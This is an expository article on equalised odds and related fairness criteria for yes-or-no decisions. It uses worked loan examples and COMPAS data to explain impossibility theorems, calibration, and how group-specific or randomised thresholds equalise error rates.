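# Equal false positive and false negative rates as fairness criteria, and whether they require a group-blind decision rule

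## What equal error rates demand, and three meanings of "group-blind"

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for procedures that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, detain a defendant before trial, or screen a patient for a disease. A procedure meets the criterion when its rate of wrong yeses is the same in every group, and so is its rate of wrong noes. The groups are usually defined by race, sex or age. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the criterion and gave it its present form. A simpler idea of fairness is that whoever decides should ignore the group. Whether the two ideas agree is not obvious, partly because people use the word "blind" for three different things.

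### One bank, two groups

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. The bank would like to know each applicant's *outcome*, which is whether they would repay. Its *decision rule* is the procedure that turns what it does know into a yes or a no. Often the bank first calculates a *score*, a number that is higher for people more likely to repay, and then accepts everyone whose score is above a *threshold*.

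The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's interactive companion to the 2016 paper, uses a hypothetical bank that gains $300 from a repaid loan and loses $700 from a default. The bank breaks even on average when an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, since 0.7 × $300 equals 0.3 × $700, and it profits on average when the chance is higher.

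Say that the bank's rule gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, the bank accepts | 40 | 24 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, the bank accepts | 10 | 14 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 38% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that would repay. The *false positive rate* is the share of applicants who would default that the bank accepts. It is 20% in both groups (10 of 50 in group A and 14 of 70 in group B). The *false negative rate* is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank turns away, also 20% in both groups. The *true positive rate* is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank accepts, which is 80% in both. The rule therefore meets equalised odds, even though it accepts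 50% of group A and only 38% of group B.

Each of these error rates is calculated among people with the same outcome, rather than among people who received the same decision. Among the bank's borrowers, 10 of the 50 from group A default (20%), as do 14 of the 38 from group B (37%). Someone comparing these default rates might well conclude that the bank is more lenient towards group B, but equalised odds does not require them to be equal.

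In symbols, let D be the decision, Y the outcome and G the group, with 1 for a yes and for repayment. Equalised odds is the condition

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

This is conditional independence: D is independent of G once Y is fixed. For someone who already knows that an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group is no help in guessing the bank's decision, and the same goes for an applicant who would default. (Another name for the condition, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses, is "separation".)

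*Equal opportunity* relaxes equalised odds by keeping only the condition for y = 1. Suppose the bank still accepted 40 of 50 good borrowers in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, but accepted 35 of group B's 70 future defaulters instead of 14. It would satisfy equal opportunity but fail equalised odds, because the false positive rates would be 20% in group A and 50% in group B. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as paying back a loan, and the main worry is that deserving people in one group are turned away more often. The lender also loses less accuracy under the weaker requirement.

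### Why not equal acceptance rates?

Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests had reached the same conditions forty years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes the surge of research that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick wrote down equal true positive and true negative rates together, which amounts to equalised odds. They were setting out the possible criteria and did not recommend this one. Research then slowed, leaving several competing definitions and no agreed way to choose between them.

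The 2016 paper started instead from White House reports of 2014 and 2016, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anybody intending it and had called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas like credit. Hardt and colleagues thought that machine learning had no sound method for this, and rejected two candidates. The first, *fairness through unawareness*, deletes the protected attribute from the data. It fails when a learning algorithm can reconstruct the group from other features, alone or in combination. The second, *demographic parity*, requires the same acceptance rate in every group.

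They had two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a bank can meet it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on the second group. The second is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 50 people in group A and 30 in group B, make no mistakes, and still fail to meet demographic parity. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, gives the medical example of heart failure, which is much more common in men than in women, so a predictor of it ought to flag more men.

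The conflict between the two criteria is a matter of arithmetic. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in acceptance is therefore

$$(p_A - p_B)\times(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

where p is the base rate. For the bank that is 0.2 × 0.6, or the 12 points in the table. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if the true and false positive rates are, a result that Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove and illustrate with mortgages. In their invented data, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers pay on time. A rule that shortlists 30% of each group, and catches 70% of the good payers in each, ends up with a false positive rate of 10% among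 the experienced and about 26% among the young. They can make all the rates agree, but only with a rule that shortlists 30% of good payers and 30% of bad ones, and a lottery would do that equally well.

One large practical advantage of demographic parity is that you can check it without knowing outcomes. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues think this is why so many legal and professional frameworks rely on acceptance rates. They also warn that when the recorded "outcome" is a human judgement, such as a past hiring decision, it may reflect past discrimination. Equalised odds is only as reliable as the outcome variable, as Hardt and colleagues also note.

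### The criterion does not depend on the rule's inputs

Suppose every applicant brings a reference from a previous lender. In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay have a favourable reference, and 20% of those who would default have one. The reference is a *signal*, meaning raw evidence that has not yet been combined with the base rate of the applicant's group. A bank that accepts everybody with a favourable reference gets exactly the results in the table, and it doesn't need to know anyone's group.

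A second bank buys a credit score that runs ten points lower for group B applicants than for group A applicants with the same reference. The bank corrects for this by setting group B's threshold ten points lower, so it accepts the same people as the first bank. Both banks satisfy equalised odds, but the second has to ask which group each applicant belongs to, which the first never does.

No check of equalised odds could distinguish these banks, because it uses only eight counts: for each group, how many of the people who would repay, and how many of those who would default, the bank accepts and refuses. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion *oblivious* because it depends only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. They chose an oblivious criterion because outsiders often cannot see how a commercial score works. Even when outsiders can, judging whether a particular feature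 is acceptable takes causal assumptions or subjective interpretation, which Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Hardt and colleagues also showed a limitation of this choice. They constructed two situations with identical joint statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, and in the other it uses only something like the applicant's wealth. Most people would probably judge the two scores differently, but an oblivious test must give them the same result. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to look more closely, and don't take the test as proof that a score is fair or unfair.

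Whether a rule with equal error rates must be blind to group depends on both the definition of equal error rates and the meaning of "blind."

### Three things people call "blind"

A *group-blind rule* in the strict sense does not take the group as an input when it makes a decision, while a *group-aware rule* does. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this requirement anti-classification: two people who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision. The usual technical convention applies the test only at the moment of decision. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a classifier as "attribute-blind" if it has no access to the group when it predicts, even if its designers used group data to train it.

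*Everyone faces the same threshold.* In their comparison of lending policies on American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues call a lender "race blind" if it uses a single threshold. Wattenberg and colleagues use "group unaware" in the same way. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps one threshold for all groups on legal grounds, but still measures how far the groups' true positive rates differ. A rule that is group-blind in this sense can still use group membership to calculate the score.

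*The decision is independent of group given the outcome.* This is equalised odds, and it is a kind of blindness in the results, because people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

The bank with the references can show how these come apart. In group A, 40 of the 50 applicants with a favourable reference would repay, or 80%. In group B it is 24 of 38, or 63%. A bank that knows the group can use those percentages as scores, and give applicants with an unfavourable reference 20 in group A and 10 in group B. A bank that does not know the group has to pool everyone, which gives a score of 73 for a favourable reference and 14 for an unfavourable one. Here are five rules it could build:

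| What goes into the score | Threshold | Group an input? | Same threshold? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference and group | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference and group | 70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference and group | 70 for A, 60 for B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reference and postcode | 70 | No | Yes | No |

The third rule uses the toy bank's break-even point of 70%. It accepts group A applicants with favourable references and nobody from group B, so the true positive rates are 80% for group A and zero for group B. The last rule makes the same decisions using postcode instead of group, assuming the two groups live in different postcodes.

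Postcode is a *proxy* here, a feature that partly or, as in this extreme case, fully reveals group membership. Some people want a blind rule to exclude proxies too. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that anyone can decide which features to exclude, since nearly every commonly used feature correlates somewhat with group membership, and some strongly correlated ones, like education in hiring, look legitimate. One way around this problem is to test how much the inputs together reveal about group membership. California requires race-blind charging, which restricts the clues to race that prosecutors may see. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluates a redaction algorithm for this purpose by measuring how well race can still be predicted from the redacted crime report.

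A score is *calibrated* if, at each of its values, the same share of every group turns out positive. The pooled score is not calibrated, since 80% of group A applicants who score 73 repay, compared with 63% of group B applicants with that score. Calibration tends to conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. Real scores can also be miscalibrated. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the version that Corbett-Davies and Goel examined does not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. A judge there can apply the same risk threshold to every defendant, which is blind in the threshold sense, while using a risk estimate that takes sex into account.

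*Designing Equitable Algorithms (2023)* describes a medical case with the same structure. A model uses race and ethnicity to estimate diabetes risk, and the same threshold applies to everyone: patients are screened if their estimated risk is at least 1.5%. Removing race and ethnicity makes the model underestimate risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimate it for White patients. Without this information, the model estimates one hypothetical patient's risk at 1.9%, above the threshold, when only 1.3% of similar patients have diabetes.

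The rule that uses only the reference is blind in all three senses, but only because favourable references happen to be as common in one group as in the other, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. Two other kinds of rule are blind in all three senses without that coincidence. One is a constant rule, which accepts everyone or no one. The other is a perfect predictor, which determines each person's outcome from individual evidence, so knowing their group adds nothing. Neither is much use as a guide, because a constant rule ignores all the evidence and a perfect predictor needs evidence that hardly any lender or court has.

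### When "positive" is bad news

An error rate alone doesn't show who the errors harm. For the bank, a positive decision is a loan, which the applicant wants. A false negative hurts a good borrower, and a false positive mostly costs the bank money. Before a trial, the positive outcome is typically a new crime and the positive decision is detention, so a false positive means jailing someone who would not have committed one.

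The switch can change the name of the rate that a criterion equalises. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, while Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equal false positive rates. Both rates concern borrowers who would repay. Hardt and colleagues count these borrowers as positives, while Corbett-Davies and Goel count them as negatives because their positive decision is to refuse the loan. Diabetes screening mixes the two patterns because the positive outcome is an illness but the positive decision is a benefit. A false negative is a sick person who never gets the test.

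## Why a shared threshold usually leaves error rates unequal

The bank in the previous section used a calibrated score and set the threshold at its break-even point of 70%. It accepted 80% of the good borrowers in group A and none in group B. The gap was that large because the bank's only evidence about each applicant was a reference. Better evidence can narrow the gap but seldom closes it. A calibrated score has to take base rates into account, so people in the group with the lower base rate tend to get lower scores, even if they would repay.

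### Equal precision, unequal false positives

The simplest version of the argument doesn't need a score at all. Call the share of accepted applicants who repay the rule's *precision* (also known as positive predictive value, or PPV). In a group with base rate p, a fraction p(1 − FNR) of applicants get a loan and repay it, where FNR is the false negative rate. A fraction (1 − p)FPR get a loan and default. Precision fixes the ratio between these two fractions: at 70% precision, for instance, the bank accepts three future defaulters for every seven good borrowers. So

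$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}},$$

and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to tools that predict reoffending:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose precision is 70% and the false negative rate is 30% in both groups. The last two factors then multiply to 0.3, so the false positive rate is 30% where the base rate is 50%, and about 13% where the base rate is 30%. With 100 applicants in each group, the bank accepts 35 of group A's 50 good borrowers and 15 of its 50 future defaulters. In group B, it accepts 21 of 30 good borrowers and 9 of 70 future defaulters. The calculation doesn't use the rule's inputs, so it applies to both group-blind and group-aware rules.

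In the COMPAS data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova found that precision was about the same for both groups when the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or higher. With equal precision, these base rates imply that the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova uses this to explain the unequal error rates that started the public dispute about COMPAS.

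Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, however. Two groups can have perfectly calibrated scores and face the same threshold of 70%, while most accepted applicants score 95% in one group and 72% in the other. Precision would then differ between the groups, so the identity alone would not rule out equal error rates. With calibrated scores, whether a shared threshold gives equal error rates depends on how each group's scores are distributed.

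### What calibration forces on the scores

Here is a calibrated score with three values, for 100 applicants from each group. The base rates are 50% and 30%, as before.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of these, would repay | Group B applicants | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |

A score of 50% means the same thing in both groups, but average scores differ. Borrowers who repay score 69% on average in group A and 54% in group B, while those who default score 31% in group A and 20% in group B.

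Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that even a better-designed score cannot remove those differences and stay calibrated, with two exceptions. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people with a negative outcome also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the evidence allows perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

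The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay (in group A, 30 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.9 = 50). Let x be the average score of future defaulters and y that of good borrowers, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Then each group must satisfy

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, x must equal three-sevenths of 1 − y. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the equations are identical and have many solutions, including the useless one of giving everybody the base rate as their score.

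Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies whether or not a score uses group membership, because it allows the features to reveal a person's group completely. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Stewart and colleagues with a later proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

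Dropping calibration as a requirement may not help, because models are often calibrated without it. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) argues that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error will often be calibrated. A lender that trains the most accurate model it can will therefore tend to get the kind of score these theorems are about.

### Camp's theorem about shared thresholds

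The theorem just described concerns average scores, so it leaves open whether error rates might happen to agree at one particular threshold. In the three-score example they don't:

| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 6% | 1.4% | 46% | 70% |

Group A has more false positives and fewer false negatives at both thresholds. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows that this pattern is unavoidable when two conditions hold.

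*Monotone calibration* means that the score is calibrated and that the share of people who turn out positive rises with the score. The score can be a probability or another scale, such as 1 to 10.

The *monotone likelihood ratio* condition holds if the share of group A with a given score, divided by the share of group B with that score, never falls as the score rises. In the example, this ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.33 to 3.

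If both conditions hold and base rates differ, then at every shared threshold that accepts some people and refuses others, the group with the higher base rate has a higher acceptance rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its precision is at least as high as the other group's, and its refused applicants are at least as likely to have been good borrowers. Under Camp's conditions, then, neither error rate can be equal across the groups. This is stronger than the earlier results, which only prevent a combination of quantities from being equal at once.

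Camp also gives a minimum size for the gaps. With A as the group with the higher base rate, at least one of these must hold:

$$\frac{\text{FNR}_B}{\text{FNR}_A}\ge\frac{p_A}{p_B} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\text{FPR}_A}{\text{FPR}_B}\ge\frac{1-p_B}{1-p_A}.$$

(Similar bounds apply to acceptance and refusal rates.) For base rates of 50% and 30%, the minimum ratios are 1.67 and 1.4. Both bounds hold at the 50% threshold in the example. At a 90% threshold, the false negative rates differ by a factor of only 1.52, but the false positive rates differ by a factor of 4.2.

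The direction of the gaps is fixed because calibration makes the share of applicants who repay at a given score the same in both groups. The number of good borrowers at each score is the number of applicants times that share, so the share cancels when we compare the groups. The ratio of A to B among good borrowers therefore rises with the score, as it does among all applicants. This means group A's good borrowers tend to have higher scores, and a larger share of them clears any threshold. The same is true of future defaulters, so a larger share of group A's defaulters clears it too.

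The bounds come from counting mistakes per 100 applicants in each group. If the bank turns away at least as many good borrowers per 100 in group B as in group A, the false negative bound follows, because group B has fewer good borrowers to divide by. If the bank turns away more good borrowers per 100 in group A, then group A must have a larger share of its applicants than group B does at some score below the threshold. By the likelihood ratio condition, the same must be true at every score above the threshold. Group A then has more false positives per 100 applicants and fewer future defaulters to divide by, so the false positive bound follows.

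Many textbook distributions satisfy the likelihood ratio condition, such as two normal distributions with the same spread. Camp cites evidence that real scores also satisfy it in predictive models of reoffending, loan approval, police searches and law school admissions, and his own check found that it holds for COMPAS. Anyone with the scores can check the condition, because it concerns the model's outputs and requires no assumption about people's true risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap between the groups doesn't close at any threshold.

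This matters for auditing because, according to Camp, the guidance in some fairness software is that the ratio of error rates between groups should lie between 80% and 125%. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a calibrated model that meets the likelihood ratio condition will fail that test at any shared threshold. Camp concludes that error rate gaps are very weak evidence of whether a model is unfair, partly because they depend on people whose scores are far from the cut-off. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the gaps can arise without any fault in the score.

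### When a shared threshold does equalise errors

A shared threshold gives equal error rates if the score is independent of group once the outcome is fixed. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that any decision based only on such a score has the same independence. The reference in the previous section also had it, although a score based on that reference alone was not calibrated within the groups. It is harder to determine when a calibrated score can have this property.

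Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, answer it for a simple case. Suppose the bank has one number for each applicant, say a measure of savings, and that the number follows a normal distribution among the good borrowers in each group and another among the future defaulters. The bank knows the group and uses it to calculate each applicant's true chance of repaying. It then applies the same threshold to everyone. Assuming that more savings point towards repayment in both groups, the true positive rates match at *every* threshold exactly when:

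- the distance between the average good borrower and the average defaulter, measured in standard deviations of the good borrowers, is the same in both groups;
- the standard deviation of the good borrowers, divided by that of the defaulters, is the same in both groups;
- the base rates are the same.

The false positive rates and acceptance rates then match too. Savings can still differ between the groups. If everyone in group B had $1,000 less than their counterpart in group A, the conditions could still hold, but the bank would need to know each person's group to correct for the difference. Sharma and colleagues also give a version for several measurements per person, where the corresponding conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

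Equal base rates are thus only one of three requirements. Suppose half of each group would repay and all the standard deviations are equal, but good borrowers and defaulters are two standard deviations apart in group A and only one apart in group B, perhaps because the bank's records on group B are worse. At a threshold of 50%, both error rates are about 16% in group A and 31% in group B. Camp's theorem doesn't apply because group B's scores bunch in the middle and the likelihood ratio falls before it rises. The direction of the gaps is also different, since group B does worse on both kinds of error. Better evidence about group B would fix this, but it wouldn't remove a gap that comes from base rates unless prediction became perfect.

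### Keeping calibration and giving up something else

Some researchers have looked for ways to keep calibrated scores and still equalise errors, at least in part.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) equalize only one error rate between groups. They define error rates using scores rather than decisions, so their "false negative rate" is the average amount by which good borrowers' scores fall short of 100%, and their "false positive rate" is the average score of defaulters. Their method randomly selects some members of the group with the lower error rate and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of repayment. The scores stay calibrated because a random selection from the group repays at that rate on average.

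In the three-score example, good borrowers' scores fall short of 100% by an average of 31 points in group A and 46 points in group B. To equalise these shortfalls, the bank would have to discard the individual scores of 79% of group A and give all those people a score of 50%. The average score of group A's defaulters would then rise from 31% to 46%, while group B's stayed at 20%, so the gap between the two groups' defaulters would more than double. The bank could not equalise the false positive side instead, because even if everyone in group B got the group's base rate of 30%, its defaulters' average would still be below group A's 31%.

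Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rates would have required scores for White defendants worse than giving each of them the base rate. On income data, equalising false negative rates between men and women was possible but widened the false positive gap. In a third test, predicting heart disease, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older adults, so equalising it added little error. They also proved that no calibrated method can achieve the equality with lower error than theirs, though they think most practitioners would object to it because it withholds information at random.

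Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, combine calibration with equal false positive and false negative rates by requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates only of the *decision* at one chosen cut-off. The bank with the references is an example, with its shared threshold of 50%. This doesn't contradict Camp, because the groups' scores alternate (10% for B, 20% for A, 63% for B, 80% for A), so the likelihood ratio goes up and down.

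More generally, a decision rule can come from a calibrated score and a given cut-off if, in each group, the people it accepts repay at or above the cut-off rate and the people it refuses would repay below it. Each person's score can then be the repayment rate of people in the same group who got the same decision. With the references, this works for any cut-off above 20% and up to 63%. It fails at the bank's break-even point of 70%, because people in group B with favourable references repay at a lower rate than that. More informative evidence allows the condition to be met at a wider range of cut-offs, and deleting features makes it harder to meet.

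For COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar used a cut-off of 54% and removed the racial gaps in both error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender using an American household survey with more than 1,800 features. The aim was to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later, and the lender approved only those with a score above about 90%. Here they equalised just the true positive rates, between people with and without education beyond secondary school:

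| Score | Lender's loss | True positive rate (more / less educated) | False positive rate (more / less educated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| All features, calibrated, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Sensitive features left out | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Leaving out the sensitive features cost the lender more than equalising error rates did, and it made good borrowers in both groups less likely to get loans. But the adjusted score has drawbacks. It takes group membership as an input, and the adjustment is partly random, so two people with identical records can get different scores. The method guarantees equality only at the cut-off the designer chose, although it can cover a small range of cut-offs with some loss of accuracy. As with the references, accepted applicants in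 one group are more likely to repay than those in the other.

Benger and Ligett's method instead requires that accepted applicants be equally likely to repay whatever their group, and that the same hold for refused applicants. Among the rules that meet this requirement, it can find the one whose error rates are closest to equal. That rule also has to use each applicant's group, and it may decide some cases at random.

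*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that refers some people to another process, such as a human reviewer, instead of deciding their cases. It selects them so that the people who remain have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Any shared threshold then gives equal error rates and equal precision among those who remain.

In the three-score example, the bank could leave out 10 group A applicants who score 50% and 20 who score 90%, and 30 group B applicants who score 10%. That leaves 70 people in each group, of whom 27 would repay. At a threshold of 50%, both groups then have a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 11%.

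With COMPAS, Canetti and colleagues had to defer about a quarter of all decisions when they deferred only White defendants or equal shares of both groups, and about 36% when they deferred only Black defendants. Many of those deferred had very high or very low scores, for which the tool's predictions were relatively certain. Deferral can also do harm, as when a defendant stays in jail awaiting another hearing. Whoever decides next faces the original problem, with base rates much further apart. Of the 30 people the bank passed on from each group, 23 would repay in group A and 3 in group B, so the base rates are 77% and 10%, compared with the 50% and 30% the bank started with.

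## How separate thresholds equalise the error rates

A bank whose shared threshold produces unequal error rates can give each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose thresholds that equalise the error rates at the lowest possible cost. Their method changes only how the bank uses its model's output, so it works even on a score bought from someone else. Researchers still use it as a starting point. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for example, equalises error rates in much this way, then adjusts the stakes of the decision so that precision matches too.

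### Correcting a yes-or-no rule

Suppose the bank has only a yes-or-no rule and no score, and half of the applicants in each group would repay. The rule has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in group A, but 30% and 60% in group B. Base rates are equal, so the error rates differ only because the bank predicts repayment less well in group B.

A *derived predictor* is a new rule that uses nothing except the old rule's output and the applicant's group, plus a coin flip if necessary. The bank can't go back to the application forms, so it has just four numbers to choose. For each group, it picks the probability k of keeping a yes and the probability t of turning a no into a yes. The group's new error rates are then

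$$\text{FPR}' = k\,\text{FPR} + t\,(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{TPR}' = k\,\text{TPR} + t\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

On a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side, the pairs of rates that the bank can achieve for a group fill a parallelogram. Two of its corners come from refusing everyone (0, 0) and accepting everyone (1, 1). The other two come from the old rule and the old rule with every decision reversed. For group B, these are (0.3, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the bank has to pick a point where the two parallelograms overlap.

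If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best point here is the one where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Group B can't do better than its old rule, with a difference of 0.3. Group A can reach that point too, so the bank leaves group B alone and moves group A there. It keeps 70% of group A's yeses and turns 20% of its noes into yeses:

$$0.7\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.3, \qquad 0.7\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.6.$$

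With 100 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers accepted, of 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Future defaulters accepted, of 50 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 20% | 35% | 35% |

In general, the bank can find the four probabilities by solving a *linear programme*, because the expected cost and all the constraints are linear in those probabilities. Standard software solves it quickly, and the only data the bank needs are the eight counts behind the error rates. But the bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides, so the corrected rule is group-aware even if the old one was group-blind.

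The best derived predictor with equal error rates depends on how much mistakes cost the bank. If the bank gains $300 from a repaid loan and loses $700 from a default, as in the earlier sections, the old rule earns $5,000 per 100 applicants in group A and loses $1,500 per 100 in group B. Every derived predictor loses money in group B unless it refuses everyone there, so the best one with equal error rates refuses everyone in both groups.

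This can happen even when the designer has the full data and wants only equal opportunity. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved that for some populations, no rule with equal true positive rates is more accurate than giving everybody the same answer. Such cases arise only when the available features leave some people's outcomes uncertain.

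### Correcting a score

A score lets the bank choose between pairs of error rates, because each threshold produces a different pair. The *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, plots these pairs for one group as the threshold moves from top to bottom. In the three-score example from the previous section, a threshold of 90% gives group A a false positive rate of 6% and a true positive rate of 54%, and a threshold of 50% gives it rates of 46% and 94%. For group B, the corresponding rates are 1.4% and 30% at the 90% threshold, and 23% and 80% at the 50% threshold.

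With fixed thresholds, the bank could equalise both error rates only by accepting everyone or no one, because no other threshold for group A gives the same pair of false positive and false negative rates as a threshold for group B.

A *randomised threshold* gets around this. If the bank flips a fair coin for each group A applicant to choose between thresholds of 90% and 50%, the group ends up halfway between those two points on the graph. Other odds give the other points on the line between them. By mixing thresholds, a group can reach its whole *convex hull*, which is the area under its ROC curve after straight lines have bridged any dips. (Hardt and colleagues ignore everything below the diagonal, since a lottery does better.)

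The bank must then choose a point that lies in both hulls. The best point is always on the upper edge of this overlap, which follows whichever group's hull is lower at each false positive rate. With the bank's usual gains and losses, the best point has a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 36%. To reach these rates, the bank accepts two-thirds of group A's applicants who score 90%. In group B it accepts everyone who scores 90% and 12% of those who score 50%. Its profit on the 200 applicants falls to $5,280, from $8,000 with a shared threshold of 70%.

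Two thresholds per group are always enough to equalise the error rates. The bank refuses everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the upper one, and accepts anyone in between with a fixed probability. For a smooth ROC curve, the problem is no longer a linear programme, but a simple numerical search solves it.

Fixed thresholds can sometimes equalise both error rates. If two groups' ROC curves cross, the bank can put both groups at the crossing point with one threshold each, although that point may be a poor trade-off. Three or more curves will rarely cross at the same point. If the curves coincide, fixed thresholds can equalise the error rates anywhere along them, as in the example of the bank whose credit score ran ten points too low for group B.

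Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the true positive rates have to match. If the score is finely graded, each group has a threshold for every true positive rate between 0% and 100%. The bank can therefore compare target rates, using the threshold in each group that produces each target, and choose the one that costs it least. In their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues needed only one threshold per racial group for equal opportunity, but used two for equalised odds.

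### When the correction is optimal

A bank can train a model without considering error rates and then adjust its decisions to meet equalised odds. Suppose it starts from the best possible score, which is each applicant's true chance of repaying given everything the bank knows, including their group. Hardt and colleagues proved that the best rule derived from this score and the group that meets equalised odds has an expected loss no higher than that of any other rule that meets them.

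Any rule that meets equalised odds, however it uses the application forms, can be replaced by one that depends only on the score and the group, with the same error rates and costs. When a group A applicant with a 70% chance of repaying comes in, the bank can swap their form for that of a random group A applicant with the same chance, and apply the original rule to that form. People with the same group and the same true chance are equally likely to repay whatever else their forms contain, so the swap doesn't change how many good borrowers and defaulters the bank accepts from each group, on average. The same argument works for equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups.

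No real bank has the best possible score. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a good approximation costs little:

$$\text{cost of corrected rule} \le \text{lowest possible cost} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

Here d measures how far the bank's score is from the ideal one. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the two scores may put different shares above a threshold, and d is the largest such difference for any group, outcome and threshold. If d is one percentage point and no mistake costs more than 1, the extra cost is at most about 0.028 per applicant.

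The guarantee is weak for a score that is far from ideal, and it doesn't cover a yes-or-no rule, however accurate. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give an example where correcting a yes-or-no rule is disastrous. In a version with numbers, half of all applicants would repay. Group A contains 95% of these good borrowers, and group B contains 95% of the future defaulters. In both groups, 90% of good borrowers and 10% of defaulters have a favourable reference.

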